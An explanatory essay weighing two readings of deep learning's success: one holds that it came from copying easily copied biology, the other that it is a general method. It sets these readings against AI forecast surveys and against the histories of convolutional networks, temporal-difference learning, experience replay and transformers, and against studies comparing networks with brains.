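# Does deep learning's success signal general progress? Two readings set against the record of AI forecasts

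## What the two readings of deep learning's success claim

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) by adjusting the connections in a network of many layers of simple units so that the network makes fewer errors on data. Since about 2012 it has driven most of the field's advances, including those in speech recognition, machine translation and game playing. Researchers disagree about how far those advances will extend. The pessimistic reading is that deep learning has succeeded by copying the parts of biology that are easy to copy, and that successes will become rarer as those parts run out. The optimistic reading is that deep learning is a general method, so success on one kind of task signals progress on most others.

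The dispute has a long history. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a cycle in which an apparent breakthrough leads to confident predictions and heavy investment, and then progress stalls. Funding and interest then fall in what is called an "AI winter", a term in use by 1984. The first winter came in the 1970s, after reports to the British and American governments were pessimistic about the field's prospects. The second began in the late 1980s, when expert systems (programs built from rules supplied by human specialists) failed in situations the rules did not cover. Mitchell, who finished a PhD in 1990, recalls being advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

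### How a neural network learns

A unit in a neural network takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is an adjustable constant. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces a score for each possible label. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are found through training rather than set by hand.

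Suppose, for example, that a network has one input, one middle unit and one output unit, and that each unit multiplies what it receives by a weight. The input is 2 and the weights are 0.5 and 3, so the middle unit produces 1 and the output is 3. The right answer is 1. If the error is half the square of the difference between the output and the right answer, the error is 2. Training then calculates the slope for each number in the network, which is how steeply the error rises with that number, starting from the output and moving backwards. The slope for the output is 2. The second weight multiplied a value of 1, so its slope is 2 × 1 = 2. The slope for the middle unit is 2 × 3 = 6, and the first weight, which multiplied an input of 2, has a slope of 6 × 2 = 12. Subtracting a hundredth of each weight's slope from that weight changes 3 to 2.98 and 0.5 to 0.38. The output drops to about 2.26,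 and the error falls from 2 to about 0.8.

The backward calculation is called backpropagation, and the small downhill steps are called gradient descent. Training a real network means repeating both over an enormous number of examples. If training goes well, the network also gives correct answers for inputs that were not in its training examples.

None of this was new in 2012. The paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that popularized the technique dates from 1986, as MIT Technology Review has pointed out. The main change since then was a greater supply of data and computing power. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, credit the breakthrough in image recognition to a collection of more than a million labelled photographs and to efficient use of graphics chips. A simpler choice of f, which passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with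 zero, also made networks of many layers easier to train. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs sorted photographs into a thousand classes, a network that used all three almost halved the error rate. LeCun and collaborators had been developing its basic design for years.

Progress continued after that. The best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. An image counted as an error only if the true label was not among the program's top five guesses. These figures come from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that is also the clearest early statement of the choice between the two readings.

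### What would count as human-level AI

Forecasts of where this leads usually concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do most or all human jobs at least as well as people. This definition leaves open how many jobs the machine must do, how much it may cost, and whether it must do physical work. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of AI forecasts for the same grant-maker, suggested requiring that the machine match the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Muehlhauser noted that someone interested in the job market might prefer a threshold of 70% of occupations at human cost. AI could reach these two thresholds many years apart.

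Forecasters define advanced AI in different ways. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, using one definition based on tasks and another based on occupations. Others use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) limits AGI to non-physical work, while 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which sets four conditions for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but applies it only to cognitive tasks.

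| Who forecast | What machines must do | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited AI scientists, in a survey by Müller and Bostrom published in 2014 (Muehlhauser) | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
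| Expert panel, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional, at up to five times the human cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters, February 2026 (80,000 Hours) | Four conditions set by the site | 2033 |
| Participants in a forecasting survey (AI Futures Project) | Every cognitive task, better than humans | 2030 |

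The forecasts of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation are hard to reconcile. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ by about 70 years, but they suggest that people who had just been asked about surgeons and truck drivers may have become more cautious, or that some thought "occupations" included physical work but "tasks" did not. The form of the question also affected the answers. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

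The choice of respondents also matters. The AI Futures Project's definition is, if anything, harder to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet its forecast date is twenty years earlier.

The two readings are harder to compare if the target is every task, because one ability that is hard to automate can delay the date for decades while machines far surpass people at everything else. Muehlhauser expected that a machine reaching human level in the last occupation on the list would probably already be vastly better than people in many of the others. A pessimist could therefore predict the date of HLMI correctly and still misjudge how soon machines could do most of the work people do.

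### The pessimistic reading

No single text states the whole pessimistic argument. Assembled from several authors, it runs as follows.

1. Past forecasts of human-level AI failed because researchers extrapolated from early successes.
2. Deep learning succeeded where scientists understood a biological mechanism and the mechanism was simple enough to copy.
3. The mechanisms behind the rest of intelligence are unknown, or too complex to copy.
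4. So deep learning's success will not extend to the rest of intelligence.

Premise 1 draws on the first-step fallacy, which is treating success on a simple version of a problem as the first step towards solving the full problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus borrowed the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards a moon landing. Mitchell applies the charge to deep learning, whose systems in 2021 still made strange errors on inputs unlike their training data. Exposing the fallacy removes one reason to expect human-level AI but gives no reason to rule it out, so the conclusion depends on premises 2 and 3.

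Constantin (2017) comes closest to stating premise 2 directly in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, which argues that image recognition worked because researchers already knew a good deal about vision. They knew that natural images are mostly smooth, which makes certain ways of breaking them up efficient, and they took inspiration from the structure of the visual cortex. Ullman (2019), in *Using Neuroscience to Develop Artificial Intelligence*, reports that deep networks matched the primate visual system more closely in the early stages of processing than in the later, more cognitive ones. This fits premise 2, but it does not prove that resembling the brain caused the networks' success.

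For premise 3, Constantin distinguishes a percept from a concept. A percept is a cluster of data points that resemble one another, such as images close to a certain stick figure. A concept, such as "man", has to survive a change in the raw data. If the camera's resolution doubles, the men in the new pictures must still be the same kind of thing as the men in the old ones. Constantin did not think anyone knew how to build concepts into a learning system. Neuroscience offered little help, since understanding of cortical circuits was still limited, as Ullman acknowledged. Ullman also stressed how much infants can do with little or no explicit training, apparently because evolution has given them useful structures in advance. Zador (2019) goes further, arguing that the genome encodes most animal behaviour as highly structured wiring present at birth. If so, a network that starts with almost no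 structure lacks something that took evolution a very long time to produce.

Still, the conclusion does not follow from the premises without a further assumption, that training cannot discover a mechanism its designers do not understand. Constantin recognised this, writing that anyone who expected general intelligence from existing methods would have to believe that networks would work out how to represent objects "under the hood", without humans understanding how. Constantin doubted it, and pointed to drug research, where bigger screening programmes and more molecular data had not reliably produced more successful drugs. The analogy may be a poor one. If training does find such mechanisms by itself, the conclusion can be false even if premise 3 is entirely true.

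Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on biological copying. Darwiche treats any behaviour as a function from inputs to outputs. Deep learning showed that some functions people associate with thought, such as recognising an object in a photograph, are simple enough for a network to represent and for a computer to estimate from available data. In this view, the discovery is mainly about those problems, which "barely rise to the level of abilities possessed by many animals". Eagles, for example, see better than any machine of the time did, but they cannot build a telescope. Darwiche expected the method to be useful only up to some limit, as expert systems were, but did not claim to know where that limit lay.

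These authors also made more careful claims than those in the numbered argument. Constantin expected that human-level AI within a century would require a conceptual breakthrough, but acknowledged that one might come. Ullman said it was an open question whether existing approaches would be enough.

### The optimistic reading

Karnofsky distinguishes intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that carry them out. People who assume that AI needs a very large number of specialised insights tend to picture the brain as a collection of very different mechanisms. They would expect automating science to take one algorithm for reading the literature, another for spotting important questions, and others for designing experiments and writing up the results. People drawn to the alternative, that a few broadly applicable approaches could bring rapid progress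 on a wide range of tasks, tend to think that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms with modest changes.

The optimistic reading takes the second side of this contrast and adds a claim about deep learning:

1. Most intellectual functions rest on a small number of underlying algorithms.
2. Deep learning is a broadly applicable method of this kind, since much the same procedure has worked on very different tasks.
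3. What is still missing will come from larger networks, more data and at most a few further advances of similar scope.
4. So deep learning's successes are evidence of progress towards most intellectual work.

In 2016 premise 2 had real but uneven support. Deep learning had cut errors in image and speech recognition and had helped the program AlphaGo beat a top professional at Go. One system reached roughly human performance on many Atari video games without separate tuning for each. Karnofsky conceded that outside such areas, deep learning often performed well below human level. Premise 3 was more speculative. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning might be enough. This view relied largely on long discussions with three early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were friends of Karnofsky, who warned that they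 were not a representative sample.

Karnofsky's conclusion was weaker than the optimistic reading. He wrote that neuroscience and AI research were "highly compatible with both possibilities", and he put the chance of AI as consequential as the industrial revolution within twenty years at 10% or more. Later optimists had more evidence, notably scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used).

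"Optimistic" here refers to the expected pace of progress, not to whether the result will be good. Karnofsky opens his essay by announcing that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, partly because of the prospect of fast progress. Darwiche, who was pessimistic about the pace, thought the talk of doomsday unjustified. The same person can also have both hopes and fears. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

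### Where the predictions differ

If the pessimistic reading is right, researchers will need a new design for each new kind of task, based on knowledge of how brains or experts do it, and successes will cluster around perception. If the optimistic reading is right, a familiar design will work on new kinds of task after modest changes, and an advance in one area will soon carry over to others.

Pessimists and optimists also expect different things from larger models. A pessimist can accept that extra size improves performance on tasks already within reach, but expects that a bigger network, trained in much the same way, will not gain abilities such as abstract reasoning that its designers do not know how to build. An optimist expects that it will, at least sometimes.

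The two sides are closer here than their conclusions suggest, because Constantin and Karnofsky both allowed for breakthroughs. Constantin counted backpropagation as a major advance and the convolutional networks used for images as a minor one, and thought it very unlikely that human-level AI would arrive without even minor advances. The transformer, a design that lets a network select which parts of its input to combine, appeared a few months later and has since dominated work on language. By Constantin's standard it is surely at least a minor advance. The success of large transformers therefore counts against the claim that deep learning was near its limits, but it does not refute the claim that something new was needed.

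Tasks with no biological model provide the sharpest test. People prove theorems and solve equations, but nobody can describe the brain mechanism well enough to copy it. Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument implies that deep learning should do badly at such work. In 2021, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton still judged deep learning strongest at perception and considered its use for deliberate, step-by-step reasoning to be in its infancy. But they noted with some surprise that transformers had already solved integrals and differential equations in symbolic form. Broad success at such tasks would be very hard to reconcile with the idea that deep learning works only by copying biology. Darwiche's version could accommodate more of these successes by treating each as another function that turned out to be simple enough to fit, but the location of the boundary would stop mattering once very few tasks remained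 outside it.

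## What deep learning copied from the brain and what it did not

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument is that deep learning succeeded where scientists understood a biological mechanism and could copy it. A likeness between a network and a brain is not enough to establish this, because engineers may have built the network for other reasons and neuroscientists may have noticed the likeness years later. For each technique, it matters whether the biology was understood first and whether anyone used it.

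### From the cat's visual cortex to ImageNet

Image recognition is the best example of deep learning copying the brain. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from cells in the visual cortex of cats, and the cells did not respond when the cats saw round spots. After several hours with one cell, they put a slide with a black dot into their instrument, and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel recalled in a passage quoted in *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research. The cell was responding to the faint line cast by the edge of the slide, not to the dot.

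Hubel and Wiesel went on to describe two kinds of cell. A simple cell fires when an edge at a particular angle appears at a particular place. A complex cell also prefers a particular angle, but the edge can be anywhere within a wider area. They proposed that the cells form a chain. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* describes the first link, in which a simple cell adds up signals from several earlier cells that cover small patches in a row, and so responds to a line along that row. In the next link, a complex cell combines signals from simple cells that share an angle but cover different places.

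Kunihiko Fukushima, of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this chain into a computer program. His network, described in *Neocognitron* (1980), alternated two kinds of layer. S-cells, modelled on simple cells, detect a feature such as a line at a certain angle. Every S-cell in a sheet has the same connection weights but covers a different part of the image. A C-cell, modelled on a complex cell, takes input from a cluster of S-cells in one sheet and responds strongly if any of them does. If the pattern moves slightly, a neighbouring S-cell fires instead and the C-cell's output hardly changes. Fukushima stacked several of these pairs of layers, each covering more of the image than the last, until a cell at the top responded to one pattern wherever it appeared.

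Here the biology clearly came first. Fukushima deliberately copied a theory of the cortex, hoping to learn how the brain recognises patterns, but he knew the theory was incomplete. Experiments had already found connections that contradicted it, and the higher stages were guesswork. Nobody knew whether real nerve cells keep their connections identical across a sheet, as the program required.

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept the alternating layers of Fukushima's network but trained them by backpropagation, whereas Fukushima's network had learned without being given the right answers. Their network read digits from American zip codes and misread 3.4% of the test digits. Each detector in the first layer covered a 5-by-5 patch, and all 576 detectors in a sheet shared the same 26 numbers. Because of this sharing, the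 network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 numbers to learn.

Le Cun and colleagues called their design "reminiscent" of the neocognitron, but they justified it on engineering grounds. They reasoned that a network with fewer adjustable numbers is more likely to work on new examples, and that a feature useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others. Following this reasoning requires no knowledge of the visual cortex. LeCun (1998) noted that the idea of connecting each unit to only a small patch of the image went back to the perceptron, an early neural network, and was almost simultaneous with Hubel and Wiesel's discovery.

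In one experiment with few training examples, a good deal of a network's accuracy came from the structure borrowed from the brain rather than from what its filters had learned. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) reports tests on photographs of about a hundred kinds of object, with only 30 training pictures of each. The best version of the network was right 65.5% of the time with trained filters, and 62.9% of the time with fixed random filters and only the final classifier trained. The random filters worked this well only if the network also discarded the sign of each filter's output and adjusted each value relative to its neighbours, a step inspired by neuroscientists' models of vision. Without those two operations, accuracy with random filters fell to 8.8%.

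Copying the brain more closely did not guarantee better results, though. HMAX, a family of models from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, used fixed edge detectors in its first stage. Judging by its name, Hminmax, an MIT entry in the 2010 ImageNet competition, appears to have belonged to this family. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest by Russakovsky and colleagues, gives Hminmax's error rate as 54.4%. The winning team relied on image features designed by engineers and had an error rate of 28.2%.

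Convolutional networks became dominant two years later. The table also includes results from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | Hand-designed features and a trained classifier |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | Hand-designed features and a trained classifier |
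| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | Convolutional network with 60 million weights |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several large convolutional networks, averaged |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Deeper and wider convolutional network |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | Convolutional networks of up to 152 layers |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | Convolutional network that reweights its own features |

Every winner from 2012 on used a structure that goes back to Hubel and Wiesel, so copying the brain may help explain why these networks beat hand-designed features. It cannot explain the fall in error from 16.4% to 3.6%, because the borrowed structure stayed much the same while the networks became easier to train and grew to as many as 152 layers, a depth that did not come from studies of the cat brain. Biology still inspired some later designs. GoogLeNet's designers, for example, drew on the Hebbian principle,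 the idea that neurons which fire together strengthen their connections.

The comparison with people also needs care. The human error rate of 5.1% came from a sample of 1,500 images, and many of the errors involved fine distinctions in a test that included 120 breeds of dog. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first machine result below that rate, 4.94%, but warned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

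### Conditioning, temporal differences and dopamine

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a more complicated history that began with the psychology of conditioning. An animal that repeatedly sees a light before getting juice comes to expect juice when it sees the light. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of this process, the expectation changes in proportion to the difference between the actual reward and the predicted one, so the animal learns only when the two differ.

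Richard Sutton, a former psychology undergraduate, and Andrew Barto, a computer scientist, developed the modern algorithms with this literature in mind, according to course material from the University of Edinburgh. Mathematicians had been working on the parallel problem of how an artificial agent should choose when its actions affect what happens next. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces that work to Richard Bellman in 1957.

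Temporal-difference learning applies the idea of surprise from one moment to the next, without waiting to see how everything turns out. It uses two formulas:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

V is the total future reward that the program predicts from a given moment, and r is the reward received between that moment and the next. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far each surprise, δ, shifts the prediction. The surprise is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when worse.

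Suppose a light comes on, a pause follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let all predictions start at 0. In the first trial, the move from the light to the pause produces no surprise. The juice then produces a surprise of 1, which raises the prediction for the pause to 0.5. In the second trial, the move from the light to the pause produces a positive surprise of 0.5, because the prediction for the pause is now 0.5, and the prediction for the light rises to 0.25. The juice produces a smaller surprise of 0.5, which raises the prediction for the pause to 0.75. After the third trial, the prediction is 0.5 for the light and 0.875 for the pause.

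After many trials, both predictions approach 1 and the juice causes no surprise. If the light comes on at unpredictable times, the surprise now occurs when the light appears, because the predicted reward jumps from 0 to 1. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, δ is 0 − 1 = −1.

Neurons that release dopamine in the midbrain behave in much the same way. They fire at an unexpected reward. Once a signal reliably predicts the reward, they fire at the signal instead, and their activity dips if the reward then fails to come, as LibreTexts' *Dopamine and Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* describes. The theory of temporal difference learning came before the recordings of this behavior, so computer scientists could not have copied it from these neurons. Starkweather and Uchida credit the theory to papers by Sutton in 1988 and by Sutton and Barto in 1990, while the recordings from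 monkeys that Montague (1996) set out to explain appeared between 1990 and 1993. Schultz, Dayan and Montague brought the theory and the recordings together in *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* (1997). Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals had rejected the 1996 paper seven times.

Sutton and Barto combined mathematics with a rule from psychology that described how animals behave, and neuroscientists later found that the result resembled a brain signal. This counts against the pessimistic reading, which holds that a mechanism has to be understood before anyone can copy it.

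### Memory replay and the Atari games

DeepMind's Atari-playing networks, which the company presented in 2013 and described more fully in 2015, combined several of these ideas. A convolutional network took in the last few screen images and estimated the future score for each possible joystick move. It was trained with Q-learning, a relative of temporal-difference learning that assigns values to actions. Backpropagation adjusted the weights to reduce the prediction error at each step.

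Such a network tends to become unstable when it is trained directly on the game as it unfolds. Successive screens are nearly identical, so the network adapts to whatever has just happened and loses what it learned before. DeepMind's programmers therefore stored each experience (the screen, the action, the change in score and the next screen) and trained the network on random samples from this store.

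DeepMind's researchers called this method, experience replay, biologically inspired. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, does something similar. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while the rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. An important difference is that rats often replay a sequence of places in order, whereas DeepMind's network needed its memories shuffled. Neuroscience may well have encouraged DeepMind to use replay, but Long-Ji Lin had already used it in reinforcement learning in 1992 for an engineering purpose, to get more out of experience that was hard to collect.

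### What engineers did not take from biology

Backpropagation is an application of calculus. Quanta Magazine's *Deep Neural Networks Help to Explain Living Brains* reports that most neuroscientists think it cannot work in real neural tissue, which lacks the necessary connections. The brain may still do something roughly equivalent. The function that replaces negative totals with zero is a mixed case, because neuroscientists had long proposed something like it, but *Deep Learning for AI* describes its usefulness for training deep networks as an unexpected discovery.

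Manufacturers designed graphics processors to draw images on screens, which requires doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training a neural network requires this too. The hardware has influenced which biological ideas engineers can use. For example, the visual cortex has many connections that run backwards or form loops. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, point out that networks with such connections run poorly on graphics processors and are hard to scale up. If large networks contain few of these connections, the reason may be the hardware rather than ignorance of the biology.

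Language models then introduced a different source of training data. In a competition with a thousand classes, a human label supplies at most log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits of information, and someone has to be paid to provide it. Text needs no labels, because a model can learn by predicting a hidden word or the next word, and the text itself contains the answer. Claude Shannon studied the prediction of English text around 1950 as a problem in information theory. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton compare learning from unlabelled data with the way people and animals pick up background knowledge by observation, but the resemblance is in what the learner achieves. No biologist had described a mechanism for acquiring language that an engineer could have programmed.

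### How the transformer works and where it came from

Transformers made the best use of this text. The central operation in these networks, attention, combines information from different words in proportion to how relevant the words are to one another.

A transformer processing the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it burst" represents each word as a list of numbers. It multiplies that list by three tables of learned weights to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. The query works like a search request, the key is like a label to match against such requests, and the value is the content the word contributes if its key matches.

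To process "it", the network scores each word by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the query for "it" and the word's key, then adding up the results. Suppose the query is (1, 2), the key for "dog" is (1, 0) and the key for "ball" is (1, 1). The scores are 1×1 + 2×0 = 1 for "dog" and 1×1 + 2×1 = 3 for "ball". The network turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Ignoring the other words, "dog" gets a share of 0.12 and "ball" a share of 0.88.

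Finally, the network averages the values in those proportions. If the value for "dog" is (10, 0) and the value for "ball" is (0, 10), the result is (1.2, 8.8), which is mostly information about the ball. The network passes this result to its next layer as part of the representation of "it".

Real transformers use much longer lists, scale the scores before converting them, and make several such comparisons in parallel in each of many layers. The calculation itself doesn't depend on word order, so designers add information about each word's position. Training adjusts the three tables of weights to improve the network's predictions, without anyone telling the network that "it" refers to the ball.

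Attention of this kind came from machine translation. Earlier translation networks had to encode a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, and they did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave the network access to all the original words, weighted by relevance. In 2017 researchers at Google removed the components that processed words one at a time, kept the attention, and called the result the transformer. Because it processes all the words of a training passage at once, it uses graphics processors efficiently. The multiplication at its core is an older idea in neural networks, and the word "attention" comes from psychology. But the people who built the transformer were trying to translate better and train faster, and they did not model it on any known brain circuit.

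### Do better networks resemble the brain more closely?

A pessimist could reply that how a design works matters more than where it came from. If the best networks always turn out to work like brains, that resemblance may be why they succeed, whether or not their designers intended it. Neuroscientists have tested this directly for vision.

Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues published the founding study in 2014. Their four-layer convolutional network recognised eight kinds of object, such as faces, boats and tables, about as well as people did in a set of 5,760 realistic computer-generated images. The researchers had also recorded activity at almost 300 sites in the visual systems of two macaques. For each site, they found the combination of artificial units that best matched its responses, then used that combination to predict its responses to new images. The predictions were good.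 The network's early layers predicted activity in early visual areas, and its late layers predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, where the brain represents whole objects.

Part of this match was built in from the start. "One directly inspired the other," Daniel Bear, a member of Yamins's group, says in Stanford News' *Deep learning comes full circle*. But the researchers borrowed only the general layout, and training on object recognition determined what each filter detected. According to Linsley and colleagues, a network trained only to recognise objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their activity.

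Later work found similar convergence in finer detail. Nancy Kanwisher's group at MIT trained one network on both faces and objects, and it separated the two in its later stages, as the human brain does. Robert Yang and colleagues trained a network on simulated smells, and it developed much the same wiring as a fruit fly's, with one-to-one connections in one layer and about seven random inputs per cell in the next. Yang cautioned that they might have been lucky. If the result holds up, it counts against the assumption that training cannot discover a mechanism unless its designers build it in, and the pessimistic conclusion depends on that assumption.

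For several years, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting how neurons respond, but the trend did not last. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys and found that the networks most accurate on ImageNet were worse at predicting the neurons' responses. One that scored 84.9% on ImageNet did no better than one that scored 74.3%. The parts of a picture that drove the neurons were mostly faces, objects and things that tend to accompany faces, whereas the units that best fitted the neurons in a highly accurate network responded strongly to backgrounds. The study covered only 95 neurons, all in face-selective areas, and 14 pictures for each monkey, but public data from three other sets of recordings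 showed the same pattern.

The follow-up by Linsley, Feng and Serre found that the match with monkey neurons improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and then declined. (This accuracy counts only a network's first guess, so it is not comparable with the top-5 figures above.) Of several hundred networks, 111 recognised objects about as well as people and four did better. All four were from the EVA family of transformers, which treat an image as a series of small patches, much as a language model treats a sentence as a series of words. An EVA network from 2023 matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019. So even in image recognition, where copying the brain had worked best, the most accurate networks had dropped much of the copied structure.

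Linsley and colleagues also showed that accuracy need not conflict with resemblance to the brain. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of pictures that helped them recognise an object. The researchers then trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on other parts, and these predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any ordinary network did. The divergence therefore seems to come mainly from the training rather than the network's layout. This gives neuroscientists a way to improve their models, but it also means that ordinary training reaches high accuracy in ways the brain does not.

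*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) reports a plateau instead of a decline. It compares more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between networks that different companies trained in different ways. Resemblance to the brain levelled off at about 0.48 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Resemblance in behaviour, meaning how far a network confuses the same objects that primates confuse, kept rising. Networks can apparently come to make the same mistakes as primates without coming to work like them inside. By the paper's fitted formulas, increasing the training compute from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ operations raises the brain score from about 0.35 to 0.44 and the behaviour score from 0.19 to 0.47. A further thousandfold increase would add only 0.03 to the brain score but 0.18 to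 the behaviour score.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), the most extensive test so far, confirms the plateau. It used eight datasets, from electrodes in monkeys and from brain scans and scalp recordings in people, and the models' resemblance to the brain levelled off in all of them. CORnet-S, a network with loops modelled on the visual cortex, resembled the brain fairly closely after very little training, while transformers lagged far behind. With more training the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. A design taken from biology seems to give a network a head start, and enough data can make up for not having one.

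It is unclear how far these scores can be trusted. Gokce and colleagues found that the scores rose most when more brain data was used to fit the formula that links units to neurons, which doesn't change the network itself. A flexible enough formula can make a poor model look good, a problem discussed in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation: When the Best-Fitting Model Isn't the Right One* (2025). There is also still little research on transformers, a newer design, as models of the brain, according to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026).

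A hearing test by Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and others exposed a deeper problem. They made artificial sounds that produced the same activity in a network as natural sounds did. If the network processed sound as people do, the artificial and natural sounds should have seemed alike to listeners. They did when the activity matched in the network's early stages, but listeners heard only noise when it matched in the later stages. Such models can reproduce human behaviour well, but McDermott told Quanta Magazine, "There's something that's very wrong about them." Josh Tenenbaum, also at MIT, objected that these networks mainly sort things into categories, while human vision also works out shapes and causes. A network that scores high on resemblance to the brain may therefore reproduce only a small part of what the brain does.

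### Which successes the copying premise explains

The premise fits image recognition up to about 2015 reasonably well. Fukushima built some of what researchers knew about the visual cortex into a program, and convolutional networks inherited it. The premise fits reinforcement learning less well, because the borrowed part was a rule about behaviour and researchers found the matching brain signal only later, and it fits language models poorly.

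The premise that deep learning copies the brain can be defended in two ways, but neither supports the prediction that progress will slow as researchers run out of brain mechanisms to copy. The first is to define copying so loosely that it includes the basic idea of simple units joined by adjustable connections, which certainly came from the brain. Researchers borrowed that idea once, in the middle of the twentieth century, and have since used it for photographs, games and text. It is a single idea rather than a stock of separate mechanisms that can run low. The second is to say that language models copy people because they learn from text that people wrote. That is true, and it may well limit what they can learn, but the limit would depend on the supply of text and what can be inferred from it, not on how much neuroscientists understand about the brain.

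## Whether the parts of the brain that can be copied are running out

Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument is that the mechanisms behind the rest of intelligence are unknown or too complex to copy. People accept it for different reasons. Some think deep learning has captured perception and little else. Some think evolution gives animals innate wiring that training can't easily replace. Others think the brain relies on a learning algorithm or reward system that nobody has discovered yet. These reasons are independent, and the language models of the 2020s have weakened some far more than others.

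### Perception as one layer of intelligence

In MIT's *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (2018), James DiCarlo, one of the neuroscientists who matched a network's units to recordings from monkeys, compares intelligence to a skyscraper. The upper floors are abilities that people know they are using, such as logical reasoning. The basement and foundations are abilities they rarely notice, such as recognising an acquaintance or following one voice at a crowded party. DiCarlo thought deep learning had come from understanding "just one layer" of the building, visual perception. He expected progress on the other layers to come the same way, once scientists had measured how the brain handles them and engineers had built on the measurements.

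Ullman gives a more anatomical reason to think that much is missing. The units in a deep network are simple and nearly identical. Neurons in the cortex come in many shapes and chemical types, connect sideways to others in the same layer, and receive signals from higher regions as well as lower ones. Network designers left out almost all of this. Ullman found it surprising that such simplified networks worked so well, and suspected that some of the missing detail would matter for tasks closer to thought.

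Darwiche's version is about how researchers measured success. Early AI researchers wanted a translation program to understand the text. People reading a foreign web page are happy with the gist, so a program can succeed commercially without understanding much. Go was the obvious objection because no animal can play it. Darwiche answered that AlphaGo combined two neural networks with search and other techniques that were decades old, so its victory did not show that one learned function could play Go at that level.

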